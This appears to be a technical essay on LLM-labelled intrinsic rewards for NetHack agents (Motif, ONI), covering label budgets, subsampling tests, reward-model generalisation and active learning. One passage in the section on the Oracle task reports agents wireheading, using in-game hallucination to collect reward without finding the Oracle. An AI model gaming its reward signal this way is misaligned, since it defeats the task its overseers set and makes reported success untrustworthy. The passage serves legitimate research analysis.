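1. The language model labels pairs of messages. Klissarov and colleagues drew 500,000 pairs of observations at random from the collection. A program searched each answer for the model's choice, asked once more if it found none, and dropped the pair if the second attempt also failed. In 5% to 10% of pairs the two messages were identical, often because both were empty, and the program recorded a tie without asking the language model.
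2. The pairs train the reward model. It uses only the message, not the rest of the screen. Klissarov and colleagues trained it on 80% of the pairs, checked it on the other 20%, and stopped after ten passes through the data, when the loss on the second group had levelled off.
3. The agent trains with the finished reward model, which no longer changes.

Labelling at this scale takes a lot of computing time. On the page for Motif's code, Klissarov and colleagues estimate that labelling 100,000 pairs takes about 72 GPU hours on V100s with Llama 2 70B, or about 32 hours with the 7-billion-parameter version. At that rate, 500,000 pairs would take the larger model about 360 GPU hours, or 15 days on one GPU and nearly two days on eight. They add that 100,000 pairs should be enough to roughly reproduce most of their results.

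Motif needs to collect labels only once for each goal. Klissarov and colleagues used the same labels for agents on five different tasks, and another agent trained on the same prompt would need no new ones. ONI labels captions again in every run. A researcher who plans to train dozens of agents with one reward might therefore need fewer labels in total with Motif, even though its first agent requires far more.

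One drawback is that the recorded games must come from an agent that already plays well enough to produce varied messages. Klissarov and colleagues trained theirs on the game score. Zheng and colleagues object that this assumes the kind of useful, frequent reward that an intrinsic reward is supposed to replace. The reward model also isn't trained on the new agent's experience, so it has to extrapolate whenever that agent reaches a part of the game that the recordings missed.

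### Ranking while the data keep growing

ONI-ranking doesn't need recorded games. While its agent plays, it draws random pairs from the list of captions the agent has encountered, sends them to the language model, and trains the reward model on the answers. The choice of captions to include in that list strongly affected learning. Unlike Motif's, the reward model takes in the game state as well as the caption, so it could give different scores to two situations with the same caption. The language model still judges only the captions.

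The main difficulty is the scale of the scores. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences, so adding 10 to every score would leave all its predictions unchanged, but an agent that earned 10 points for every empty message would learn nothing useful. Motif solves this by standardising the scores. It computes their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the recorded data and rewards only messages above a cutoff $\nu$:

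$$r_{\text{int}}(o_t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{r_\phi(o_t) - \mu}{\sigma} & \text{if } \dfrac{r_\phi(o_t) - \mu}{\sigma} > \nu \\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For example, if the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.8, a message with a score of 2 gets a standardised reward of 2. The count correction then reduces this to 0.25 the second time the message appears in a game. Motif's cutoff is the median, so messages in the lower half of the scores give no reward. This removes some of the noise caused by the language model's mistakes, but it also discards information. The message for kicking one's own kitten has one of the lowest scores, yet it gives the agent the same reward of 0 as any other message below the median.

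In Motif, $\mu$, $\sigma$ and $\nu$ can stay fixed because the data and the reward model are finished before the agent starts training. In ONI, both keep changing as the agent trains. If training raised every message's score by 1 and the mean stayed fixed, the agent would get more reward without playing any better. ONI-ranking therefore replaces the fixed mean and standard deviation with running values computed from the agent's experience.

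It also can't take a median from a finished dataset, so it uses a cutoff from the standard normal distribution. Zheng and colleagues first gave this cutoff as 1.96, which only 2.5% of a normal distribution exceeds. The journal version gives it as 0, which half of the distribution exceeds. The real scores may not be normally distributed, especially since most screens have no message and so share the same empty caption. The share of observations that earn a reward could be quite different from 2.5% or 50%.

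### What one label buys

In ONI, comparing two captions takes more computation than labelling one because the language model has to write a longer answer. For a single caption, it writes one sentence of analysis, but for a pair it has to analyse both captions and then compare them. The comparison prompt is shorter, even though it contains two captions, because the single-caption prompt includes four worked examples and the comparison prompt has none.

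As a result, ONI-ranking gets fewer labels in the same time. In the journal version, the plots of label counts go up to 400,000 for ranking and to between 600,000 and 800,000 for the other two methods. These are only axis limits, but they suggest that a comparison takes about as long as one and a half to two single labels. Since each comparison involves two captions, the time per caption is probably about the same or a little lower.

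A yes-or-no label says whether one caption is helpful, so 1,000 labels are enough to sort 1,000 distinct captions into helpful and unhelpful. The system can use each label immediately, with or without a reward model. A single comparison, by contrast, doesn't give either caption a reward. It might show that finding a passage is better than hitting a wall, but not whether finding a passage deserves a reward. To determine that, the system needs scores based on many comparisons and a cutoff.

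In return, comparisons can produce a finer scale. A thousand captions form 499,500 pairs. Sorting them into a complete order takes at least about 8,500 comparisons, even with correct answers, no ties and the best choice of pairs. Random pairs would take many more. A reward model doesn't need a complete order, because it applies what it learns about one text to similar texts, but the calculation gives some idea of how many comparisons the extra detail can require.

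Comparisons also make poor entries for a lookup table, because the exact pair may never come up again and the agent needs a reward for a single caption. The system must first fit scores to the comparisons, and extending those scores to new captions requires a learned reward model. Yes-or-no labels are therefore better for a researcher who wants to keep the option of using a lookup table. On the early-game tasks that Zheng and colleagues tried, the finer scale from comparisons brought no significant gain over classification.

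### The cost of running the network

A reward model also takes computing time from the agent. Zheng and colleagues found that training the classifier slowed ONI from about 30,000 steps a second to about 26,000, a drop of 13%. At these speeds, 2 billion steps take about 18.5 hours without a reward model and 21.4 hours with one.

The slowdown is far smaller than with pretrained sentence embeddings, because the network is small. The 26,000 figure is for the classifier. ONI-ranking may well be slower, since its network also processes the game state.

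An A100 could produce about 120,000 labels in those extra three hours, or 15% of the 810,000 that ONI collects in a full run. The classifier therefore makes up for its extra processor time if it lets the agent do equally well with about 15% fewer labels.

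## What happens to each when most labels are withheld

Zheng and colleagues tested much larger cuts than 15%, training agents on a random 10% of the language model's finished labels and then on a random 1%. With 1% of the labels, agents that used the lookup table did much worse than with all of them, while agents that used the classifier did about as well.

### Results with all the labels

The main comparison covers four NetHack tasks, and Zheng and colleagues averaged the results over five full-length runs with different random seeds. The table below lists the tasks and the weight $\beta$ that each method gave to the intrinsic reward. The last column shows roughly how well the best agents did, estimated from the axes of the plots.

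| Task | What earns the task's reward | β, lookup table | β, classifier | β, ranking | Top of the plotted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Points in the game | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2,000 to 3,000 points |
| Oracle | Finding the Oracle | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 40% to 60% success |
| Staircase, level 3 | Reaching the staircase | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 80% to 100% success |
| Staircase, level 4 | Reaching the staircase | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 80% to 100% success |

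The classifier did modestly better than the lookup table on all four tasks. With only five runs per method, a small lead on one task could easily be luck. Leading on all four is less likely to be luck, because the classifier would have only a 1 in 16 chance of doing so if the two methods were equally good. The classifier also matched Motif on every task except Oracle, where it still did well.

The different weights probably don't explain the lookup table's lower results. Zheng and colleagues multiplied the reward for the sparse tasks by 10 before training, so finding the Oracle, which has a reward of 50, counted for 500. A helpful message counted for 0.5 with the lookup table and 0.4 with the classifier. Zheng and colleagues found that larger weights helped on the sparse tasks, so this difference should have favoured the lookup table if it had any effect.

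Zheng and colleagues also trained agents with no task reward and measured the agents' experience level, depth in the dungeon, gold collected and number of places explored. In the 2024 version of the paper, ONI-ranking did best on experience level and the classifier did best on the other three measures. In the journal version, the classifier beat Motif on three of the four.

### Discarding finished labels

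In the subsampling experiment, the program simulated a smaller labelling budget by discarding labels after the language model had produced them but before storing them. This saved no computing time. The subsampling rate $q$, the share of labels the program kept, was 0.1 or 0.01.

The published curves cover only the Oracle task and show the average task reward per game, on axes that extend to a little over 20. Finding the Oracle gives a reward of 50, so an average of 20 means the agent found her in about 40% of games. At a rate of 0.01, the lookup table's results fell sharply, while the classifier's stayed comparable to its results with all the labels. Zheng and colleagues mention no such fall for the lookup table at 0.1.

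One per cent of the 810,000 labels in a full run on an A100 would be about 8,100. But the axis for the number of labels ends between 200,000 and 300,000, so these runs seem to have collected fewer. The smaller number would fit a language model running on the slower V100. A rate of 0.1 would then leave 20,000 to 30,000 labels, and a rate of 0.01 would leave 2,000 to 3,000, or one for every 700,000 to 1 million steps. The calculations below assume 250,000 labels before discarding.

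### What the lookup table loses

The damage to the lookup table depends on whether a caption can be labeled again after the program discards its label. Under ONI's usual rule, any caption the agent encounters that isn't in the table joins the queue, so the language model would eventually label it again. But ONI also avoids sending the same caption to the language model twice. If it does this by keeping a record of every caption it has ever sent, a discarded label is lost for the rest of the run. Zheng and colleagues don't specify which happens.

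Suppose that discarded labels are lost for good. Each caption then stays in the lookup table with probability $q$, and the expected coverage is

$$\mathbb{E}[C(H_q)] = \sum_{c \in H} q \, p(c) = q \, C(H),$$

where $H$ is the full lookup table and $H_q$ is what remains of it. A rate of 0.01 therefore cuts the expected coverage to a hundredth. Individual runs can differ a great deal from this average, because the variance is

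$$\text{Var}[C(H_q)] = q(1-q) \sum_{c \in H} p(c)^2,$$

which is large when a few captions make up much of the agent's experience.

In the invented example of 100 games, labels on the 10 common and 100 occasional captions covered 85% of the messages. If the program kept labels at a rate of 0.01, the expected coverage would be 0.85%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. About a third of runs would keep none of the 110 labels. About one run in ten would keep a label for at least one of the common captions, each of which covers 6% of messages. Two researchers who ran the same experiment could therefore get quite different results just because the program kept different labels.

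Now suppose discarded captions return to the queue. The chance that a caption is still missing after the language model has labelled it $k$ times is $(1-q)^k$. On average, a caption needs $1/q$ labels before the program keeps one, which is 10 labels when $q = 0.1$ and 100 when $q = 0.01$. The next table shows the effect on captions that take up different shares of the language model's work.

| Share of all labels that go to the caption | Number of labels in a run | Chance of entering the lookup table, rate 0.1 | Chance of entering the lookup table, rate 0.01 | Average wait at rate 0.01 |
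|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,500 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 4% of the run |
| 1 in 1,000 | 250 | nearly 100% | 92% | 40% of the run |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25 | 93% | 22% | longer than the run |

These figures treat each caption's share as fixed until it enters the lookup table. In practice, the share would rise as the more common captions entered and stopped using up labels, so the less common ones would do somewhat better than the figures suggest. Even so, many captions enter late or never at a rate of 0.01, though the most common still enter quickly. At 0.1, nearly every caption that matters enters the table, mostly early in the run.

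This fits the reported results better than permanent loss does. If discarded labels were lost for good, a rate of 0.1 would remove nine tenths of the coverage, and much of the damage should appear at that rate. The argument isn't conclusive, because a tenth of the helpful captions might be enough to guide an agent to the Oracle.

### Why common captions are not enough

The episodic count correction makes the loss worse, because the intrinsic reward in a game depends mostly on how many different captions are rewarded. Before the weight $\beta$ is applied, 10 helpful captions that each appear a thousand times produce a total reward of about 12, while 30 helpful captions that each appear once produce a total of 30.

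In the invented example, suppose that the common captions are restored to the lookup table but the occasional ones are not. Coverage then drops only from 85% to 60% of messages, but the labelled share of first appearances drops from 67% to 11%. If helpful messages are equally likely in each group, the agent loses about five sixths of its intrinsic reward.

A larger $\beta$ could restore the total reward but not the guidance, because the agent would get more for the few things it is already rewarded for and still nothing for the others.

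### Why the classifier needs fewer labels

The classifier can work with a few labels from each family of similar captions. These families can be large in NetHack because the game often prints several events together. One example in ONI's prompt is "You kill the goblin! Welcome to experience level 4", which the lookup table would store separately from the same message with a different monster or level.

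A random sample of labels includes members of every large family in roughly the right proportions. Suppose that discarded labels are lost for good, that the rate is 0.01, and that the network needs at least three labelled examples (an illustrative number) to recognise a family.

| Distinct captions in the family | Share in the lookup table, on average | Labelled examples, on average | Chance of at least three examples |
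|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 8% |
| 300 | 1% | 3 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | over 99% |

With a family of 1,000 captions, the classifier would almost certainly have enough examples, but the lookup table would still miss 99% of the family. With a family of 100, both would usually fail. The classifier has no advantage on a helpful message with no close relatives. If "You find a hidden passage." were such a message and its label were permanently withheld, both methods would probably miss that reward.

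A few thousand labels are also a larger sample than they may seem. When Zheng and colleagues had one version of ONI-ranking store each caption only once, its list stopped growing at about 70,000 captions, so labels on 2,500 different captions would cover 3.6% of it. That agent failed to learn, however, and a more successful one would probably meet more different captions, so the same labels would cover a smaller share.

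If discarded captions return to the queue instead, the classifier has labels for most of the very common messages, as the lookup table does. It can then use those labels to reward the less common messages still in the queue.

### Training on a few thousand labels

When the program discards most labels, it is unclear whether the discarded ones count toward the 25,000 that ONI needs before continuous training begins. If only kept labels count, a run at a rate of 0.01 never comes close to 25,000, and a run at 0.1 gets there near the end, if at all. The network would then get only occasional updates for all or nearly all of either run.

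Even this would be plenty of training. ONI labels captions in batches of 100, so 250,000 labels arrive in 2,500 batches. If the network made three updates per batch, each on 256 examples, it would process about 1.9 million examples by the end of the run. That is several hundred passes through 2,500 labels. Klissarov and colleagues trained Motif's reward model for only ten passes.

If discarded labels count as well, continuous training starts about a tenth of the way through the run. At a rate of 0.01, the program would have kept only about 250 labels by then, and training on them over and over would cause the overfitting that the rule should prevent.

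In both cases the network trained on the same few labels many times, and the agent still did about as well as before. Either overfitting was mild or the Oracle task does not require a very accurate classifier.

### Whether the classifier really generalised

Zheng and colleagues conclude that a learned reward model can reduce the number of labels needed because it generalises to new captions. This is the most natural explanation, but the experiment measured the agent's success, not the classifier's accuracy. One could test generalisation directly by comparing the classifier's predictions with the discarded labels, which the language model had already produced.

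A classifier could be fairly inaccurate and still help, as ELLM-BoW's crude word matching did. In an extreme case, a classifier trained on too few labels might call almost every message helpful. With the count correction, it would then reward the agent for almost every message that was new in the current game. A simple novelty reward does nearly the same thing without any labels.

Earlier tests on these tasks provide some evidence against this possibility. Zheng and colleagues note that three novelty rewards (RND, NovelD and E3B) did not improve on the task's own reward in those tests. But those methods measure novelty in different ways. A better control would be an agent that earns the same reward for every message, with the same count correction. If it found the Oracle as often as the agent with 1% of the labels, the classifier's success at that rate would be weak evidence of generalisation.

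### How well the test represents a small budget

If discarded captions return to the queue, subsampling at 0.01 is a good approximation of a language model a hundred times slower. In both cases, about one request in a hundred leads to a stored label, and a common caption gets another chance each time it appears.

If discarded labels are lost for good, the test is unfair to the lookup table. A slow language model would eventually label the most common captions and keep those labels, whereas permanent discarding gives every caption a 99% chance of losing its label, however common it is. A lookup table with a real budget of 2,500 labels could therefore do much better than the experiment suggests, and the classifier's advantage would be smaller.

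The experiment also doesn't show how many labels the classifier saves. If the lookup table did reasonably well at a rate of 0.1, it needs between 2,500 and 25,000 labels on this task, while the classifier needs 2,500 or fewer. The classifier could therefore need only slightly fewer labels than the table, or a tenth as many or less. Narrowing that range would take more runs at rates between 0.01 and 0.1, and some below 0.01.

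### One task in the early game

The Oracle task is an awkward choice for the only published test, because agents can earn its reward without finding the Oracle. In *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, D'Oro describes agents trained with Motif doing this. Wireheading means obtaining a reward by manipulating the signal instead of doing the task. The agents relied on hallucination, which makes NetHack creatures appear as something they are not. This behavior emerged only when the agents trained on the task's reward and the intrinsic reward together, and only with some wordings of the prompt.

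Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that earlier agents solved the task in unexpected ways, but kept it because it is still difficult. If some of their own agents used a similar trick, the results at 0.01 could depend heavily on a few messages related to that trick. A subsampling test on the staircase tasks would be easier to interpret.

All of these experiments also take place near the start of the game. In the runs without task reward, the plotted average depth reaches only about the third of more than 50 levels, so the agents meet only a small part of NetHack's vocabulary, which favours the lookup table. Zheng and colleagues expect the classifier's lead to grow when captions are noisier or more varied, and suspect that ranking would also become more useful, but they tested neither prediction.

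## More labels or more useful labels

Zheng and colleagues also tried giving their agents more labels. Running the language model on four V100s instead of one roughly doubled the number of labels, but agents trained with the three versions of ONI did not do significantly better on the Score and Oracle tasks. In a separate comparison, ONI-classification did about as well with a V100 as with the faster A100.

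### Why twice as many labels might not help

Zheng and colleagues suggest that many of the labels are redundant and do nothing to improve the reward model. This fits the subsampling result, in which the classifier did about as well with 1% of the labels.

A new label in a lookup table is wasted only if the caption is unhelpful or the agent never sees it again. With ONI's queue, many new labels probably go to captions that never reappear. The queue moves a caption to the top each time the agent sees it, so even a slow language model soon labels the frequent ones. A faster model also labels captions further down, which the agent saw a while ago and may never see again. In the invented example of 100 games, doubling the table from 110 labels to 220 by adding rare captions would raise its coverage only from 85% to about 85.6%.

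Something other than labels may also have limited the agents, which all used the same kind of policy network and trained for the same 2 billion steps. If an agent dies because it fights badly, a more accurate reward for opening doors won't save it, even if every label adds new information.

An earlier test suggests that the language model's judgements do matter. Klissarov and colleagues trained a version of Motif that ignored these judgements and gave a reward of 1 for every message, and the agent made no meaningful progress on the Oracle task. This result also makes it less likely that ONI's classifier succeeded with 1% of the labels simply by calling almost every message helpful.

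Finally, the test may have been too small to detect an improvement. Zheng and colleagues don't give the number of runs for this test, but they used five per method in their main comparison. Suppose they used five again and success rates varied between runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two averages would then be $10\sqrt{2/5}$, or about 6.3 points. A difference would have to be about 15 points to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test could easily miss an improvement of 5 or 10 points.

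### Storing each caption only once

The choice of captions made a much bigger difference in a test of the list from which ONI-ranking draws its pairs. In one version, the list included every caption the agent encountered, including repeats, so it kept growing throughout the run. In the other, ONI added a caption only if it wasn't already on the list, and the list levelled off at about 70,000 captions. ONI-ranking learned only when the list included repeats.

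Zheng and colleagues suspect that removing repeats left too few comparisons involving common captions, such as the blank message. With 70,000 distinct captions, the blank message appears in about one pair in 35,000, so 100,000 comparisons would include it about three times. If the blank message made up a quarter of the list instead, about 44,000 comparisons would include it.

A wrong score for the blank message can ruin training even though the count correction limits how much any one caption can earn in a game. One possible reason is that ONI-ranking standardises its scores with a running mean over the agent's experience, most of which is blank. Suppose 80% of screens are blank and the other messages have an average score of 0. If the blank message correctly scores −1, the mean is −0.8, and a helpful message with a score of 1.5 is well above it. If the network wrongly gives the blank message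 a score of 2, the mean rises to 1.6, so the helpful message falls below average and earns nothing.

ONI-classification also labels each distinct caption only once, yet it works well. Its threshold is fixed, so a mistake about the blank message cannot change the threshold for every other message. One yes-or-no label is enough to judge the blank message, but three random comparisons are not.

The 70,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the 810,000 captions that ONI labelled in a full run, since ONI avoids labelling the same caption twice. Zheng and colleagues don't explain the difference. The runs weren't the same, though, and the ranking agent that failed probably saw less of the game.

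### Accuracy on common captions and coverage of rare ones

Let $e(c)$ be 1 if the reward model gives caption $c$ the wrong label and 0 if it gives the right one. The share of messages for which the agent gets a wrong reward is

$$E_{\text{agent}} = \sum_c p(c)\,e(c),$$

where $p(c)$ is the caption's share of all messages. Training on each of $n$ distinct captions equally often targets a different error rate:

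$$E_{\text{distinct}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_c e(c).$$

A reward model's accuracy on distinct captions can differ greatly from its accuracy on the messages the agent sees. In the invented example, a model that was wrong about the 10 common captions and right about the other 3,100 would be 99.7% accurate on distinct captions but only 40% accurate on messages.

Sampling captions at their natural frequencies avoids this problem but wastes labels. Two captions that each make up 5% of the list would be compared with each other in 0.5% of random pairs, or 2,000 of 400,000 comparisons. The language model would give nearly the same answer each time, because ONI runs it at a setting that makes its answers vary little.

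The language model could avoid some of this waste by labelling each caption or pair only once. The program could then use that label in training as often as the caption or pair comes up in the agent's experience. Common captions would get their proper weight without needing repeated labels. Rare captions would still need labels of their own, and a very common caption could crowd them out of training. A compromise is to sample in proportion to the square root of frequency, so that a caption seen 10,000 times counts 100 times as much as one seen once. Zheng and colleagues did not test either approach.

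### Ways of choosing what to label

Active learning means choosing which examples to label so that a limited number of labels improves a model as much as possible. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes the usual loop. The program draws some unlabelled candidates, scores them by how useful their labels are likely to be, and sends the highest-scoring ones for labelling. It then trains the model on the new labels and repeats the process until the budget runs out.

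*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) lists several scoring rules, including the model's uncertainty, disagreement within a committee of models, and how much a label is expected to change the model. The table below shows how five rules would work with NetHack captions.

| Rule | Caption that comes first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Newest first (ONI's rule) | The one the agent saw last | Takes no account of whether the caption will return |
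| Frequency | The unlabelled one the agent has seen most often | Leaves rare but important events until last |
| Uncertainty | The one with a predicted probability closest to 0.5 | Misses captions on which the model is confidently wrong |
| Ensemble disagreement | The one on which several reward models differ most | Needs several models |
| Diversity | The one least like those already labelled | Can spend labels on oddities that never return |

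A lookup table makes no predictions, so it provides no measure of uncertainty or disagreement for choosing which captions to label. Frequency is probably the best criterion, ideally measured as the number of games in which a caption appears, because of the count correction.

With a reward model, choosing captions to label by uncertainty can give different results from choosing them by disagreement. Suppose five networks, each trained from a different random start, give one caption probabilities of 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, and all give another caption 0.5. Both captions average 0.5, so a rule based on uncertainty in the average prediction would treat them alike. But the networks disagree about the first caption, so a label would probably reduce that disagreement. They all give the second caption even odds, perhaps because the language model labels such messages inconsistently, and another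 label would change little.

An ensemble might also help with ONI's tendency to produce outputs close to 0 or 1. A score of 0.99 from one network looks certain, but if a second network gives the same caption 0.01, the caption clearly needs a label. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) uses uncertainty more directly during training, by sending pairs of responses to a strong language model only when the reward model is uncertain about them.

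Diversity matters most when the program chooses many captions at once, as ONI would because it labels them in batches of 100. If the network is unsure about "You destroy the gnome zombie!", it is probably unsure about every other zombie caption too, so nearly all of the 100 most uncertain captions could be about zombies. According to *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024), simple methods choose redundant examples in this way when they pick a whole batch.

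### Ranking three captions

One way to combine two of these rules is to multiply a caption's frequency by the reward model's uncertainty about it. If the model predicts "helpful" with probability $p$ and its probabilities are well calibrated, the chance that the thresholded prediction is wrong is the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. Multiplying this chance by the number of times the caption appears gives the expected number of wrong rewards that a correct label would prevent.

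The numbers below are invented and again cover 100 games.

| Caption | Appearances | Games with the caption | Predicted probability of "helpful" | Chance of a wrong prediction | Expected wrong rewards | Expected wrong first rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That door is closed." | 1,200 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 12 | 1 |
| "You destroy the gnome zombie!" | 40 | 30 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 14 | 10.5 |
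| "You see here a runed dagger." | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The door would rank first by frequency alone, and the dagger by uncertainty alone. Multiplying the two puts the zombie first, followed by the door and the dagger. With the count correction, the last column is the better guide because it includes only the first appearance in each game. The zombie still ranks first there, but the dagger ranks above the door.

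The result depends heavily on the small probabilities. If the network is overconfident and the real chance of a mistake about the door is 3%, the door accounts for 36 expected wrong rewards and easily overtakes the zombie in that column. The method also undervalues the zombie label, because that label would help the network with other zombies too. A fuller calculation would add up the expected mistakes on all the captions a label could correct.

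### Savings from choosing labels

Researchers were choosing comparisons this way before language models acted as judges. PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) trained simulated robots on comparisons between short clips of their behaviour, and could choose clips on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed. B-Pref, a benchmark from the same group, tested such methods with simulated teachers that made mistakes.

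Most of the recent evidence comes from training language models to give better answers. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* reports that its method needed 33% fewer labels than choosing examples at random on a set of preferences from Reddit, and 68% fewer on a set based on news articles. It also notes that earlier attempts had found no benefit, arguably because the models' uncertainty estimates were poor.

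*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared many selection rules under the same conditions. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote answers, a rule picked two of them, and a language model judged which was better. The researchers used the resulting preferences both to fine-tune a language model directly and to train a reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model's benchmark scores, which were 0.506 for fine-tuning and 0.290 for reward modelling.

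| Pair the rule selects | Improvement from fine-tuning | Improvement in the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Two random answers | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| The pair with the most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers that are both likely to be good (DTS) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| A likely good answer and a likely bad one (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| The pair with the largest plausible difference in quality (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |

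Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second as significant. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pair was worse than choosing at random for fine-tuning and no better for the reward model. The two rules for choosing pairs with large differences in quality beat random choice on both.

With these rules, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better fine-tuning results than 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full dataset, a much smaller reduction. Melikidze and colleagues note that random choice did well for reward models and suggest that variety matters more there than a large difference in quality. The reward-model figures are more relevant to a system like ONI. The reductions apply only to the number of chosen pairs, because the researchers generated and scored answers for every prompt in advance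 to make the comparison easier.

The preference for large differences conflicts with *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), which argues that near-ties are the most informative pairs and reports improvements from choosing them. The Bradley-Terry model supports this argument. If it gives one side a probability $p$ of winning, the information the answer provides about the difference in scores is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.11 when $p$ is 0.88.

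But that calculation measures how precisely the labels determine the scores, not how much they help a system trained on them. Learning that killing a newt is very slightly better than killing a jackal would hardly change how an agent plays. The answers to near-ties are also more likely to be arbitrary. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that such methods often rely on approximations whose accuracy for deep networks has not been fully studied.

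The clearest negative result comes from Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They fine-tuned language models with up to 7 billion parameters on comparisons of the models' own answers, choosing them either at random or with a rule based partly on uncertainty. The rule gave no consistent advantage, whether the judge was a trained reward model or a version of GPT-5, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random choice. Oh and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers are already relevant and varied enough for random choice to work well.

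The rule did help with one fragile model, Gemma-2B. In the harmlessness tests, random choice reduced its average accuracy on general benchmarks by about 10 to 12 percentage points, depending on the judge, because some runs collapsed. With the rule, average accuracy hardly changed. Oh and colleagues tried only one selection method, so a different one might have done better.

At the other extreme, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the results of conventional training on 200,000. They extrapolate that the advantage will reach a factor of 1,000 with a million labels. The tenfold reduction can't be attributed to selection alone, because Asghari and colleagues also changed the reward signal and updated the models as labels arrived, whereas the conventional method used a fixed dataset. ONI already gets whatever benefit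 comes from labelling during training.

These studies are an imperfect guide to NetHack, where captions repeat far more than a chatbot's answers do. A random draw from the agent's experience would return the same few captions repeatedly, so even ONI's rule of skipping labelled captions is a useful form of selection. Selection would also take less computation than in these studies, because ONI's classifier already computes a probability for each caption, and ranking captions by uncertainty would add almost no work. Using an ensemble would require more computation.

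### Cutting down Motif's dataset

Klissarov and colleagues tested how much of Motif's labelled dataset they could remove. They started with all 500,000 pairs and noted the final score of the game each observation came from. In one set of experiments, they discarded pairs with an observation from the lowest- or highest-scoring games, cutting 5%, 15%, 25% or 35% at each end. In the other set, they discarded pairs with an observation from any game that scored above a maximum, which they lowered in steps from 1,300 points to 400.

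The first kind of cut keeps a pair only if it keeps both observations in the pair. If the observations are independent and the cut removes a share $\eta$ of them at each end, a share $(1-2\eta)^2$ of the pairs remains. Removing 25% at each end therefore leaves about 125,000 pairs, and removing 35% leaves about 45,000.

When Klissarov and colleagues removed up to 25% at each end, or capped the score at 700, around 100,000 pairs remained, and agents trained on them did almost as well as before. Performance collapsed when they removed 35% or capped the score at 400, which left a few tens of thousands of pairs.

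Each cut made the dataset less varied as well as smaller, so the results don't establish that Motif needs somewhere between 50,000 and 100,000 comparisons. Games that end with fewer than 400 points probably contain few of the events that a better player encounters, and no number of labels on such games would teach the reward model about the missing ones. Training a reward model on 45,000 pairs drawn at random from the full dataset could separate the two effects. If that model worked well, the problem would be the lack of variety.

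ONI's subsampling test comes closest to isolating the effect of the number of labels, because it removed labels at random and left their variety mostly intact. Its classifier worked with a few thousand labels, which suggests that the loss of variety caused much of the drop in performance in Motif. The two results are only loosely comparable, though, because Motif trains a reward model on comparisons, and that may take more labels than a classifier needs.

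The 700-point cap also shows that the recorded games don't have to come from especially good players, which makes Motif's need for existing recordings a little easier to meet.

### A smaller language model as the labeller

A researcher can also get more labels, at lower quality, by using a smaller language model. Klissarov and colleagues found that when Llama 2 supplied the labels, agents reached the third level's staircase more often as the model grew from 7 billion parameters to 13 billion and then 70 billion. On the Oracle task, agents also succeeded much more consistently with the largest model than with the other two.

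Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with the newer Llama 3.1. They trained Motif agents on labels from the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions, with five runs each, and found no significant difference on the Score or Oracle tasks, so they used the smaller model for ONI. The likely explanation for the similar results is that the newer small model has learned enough about NetHack to label early-game messages well, though five runs could again be too few to detect a modest difference.

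A faster but less accurate labeller can be worth using, depending on the kind of mistakes it makes. If a random share $\varepsilon$ of its yes-or-no answers are wrong, a reward model needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels to detect the same pattern. With 10% errors, that is about 1.6 times as many. In the Motif estimates, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 labelled 2.25 times as fast as the largest one. At that speed, the smaller model would need less time to label enough data for the same pattern as long as its random error rate stayed below about 17%, even if the larger model made no errors.

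This doesn't apply to lookup tables, which keep every mistake, or to systematic mistakes. If a small language model doesn't recognize an item as valuable, it will probably mislabel every message about that item, and a reward model trained on more of its labels will only learn the mistake more thoroughly.

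## How the number of labels grows with the variety of situations

The experiments so far took place near the start of one game. To estimate what a more varied task would cost, it helps to split the cost of an intrinsic reward into parts:

$$\text{cost} = n\,p + T + N u.$$

Here $n$ is the number of labels, $p$ the price of one label, $T$ the cost of training a reward model, $N$ the number of steps the agent takes, and $u$ the cost of computing the reward at one step. A lookup table costs nothing to train and almost nothing to run, so its total cost is about $np$.

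For ONI, all of these can be measured in processor time. ONI averages 11.5 labels a second, so $p$ is about 0.087 seconds. Training and running the classifier ($T + Nu$) add about 2.85 hours to a full run, or about 5 millionths of a second per step.

More varied situations mostly increase the number of labels needed, $n$, and how fast $n$ grows depends on the method. They barely change the price of a label or the cost of running the model.

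### How quickly new captions appear

An exact-match table needs one label for each distinct caption worth covering. Linguists have a rule for a similar quantity, the number of different words in a text. Gustav Herdan described it in 1960, but it is usually called Heaps' law:

$$D(m) = K m^b,$$

where $D$ is the number of distinct items among the first $m$, and $K$ and $b$ are constants that researchers fit to the data. For English text, $K$ is typically between 10 and 100 and $b$ between 0.4 and 0.6.

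Suppose an agent's messages follow this law with $K = 10$ and $b = 0.5$. At any point, the share of messages that are new is the slope of the curve, $bD/m$.

| Messages seen | Distinct captions | Share of messages that are new at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 0.5% |
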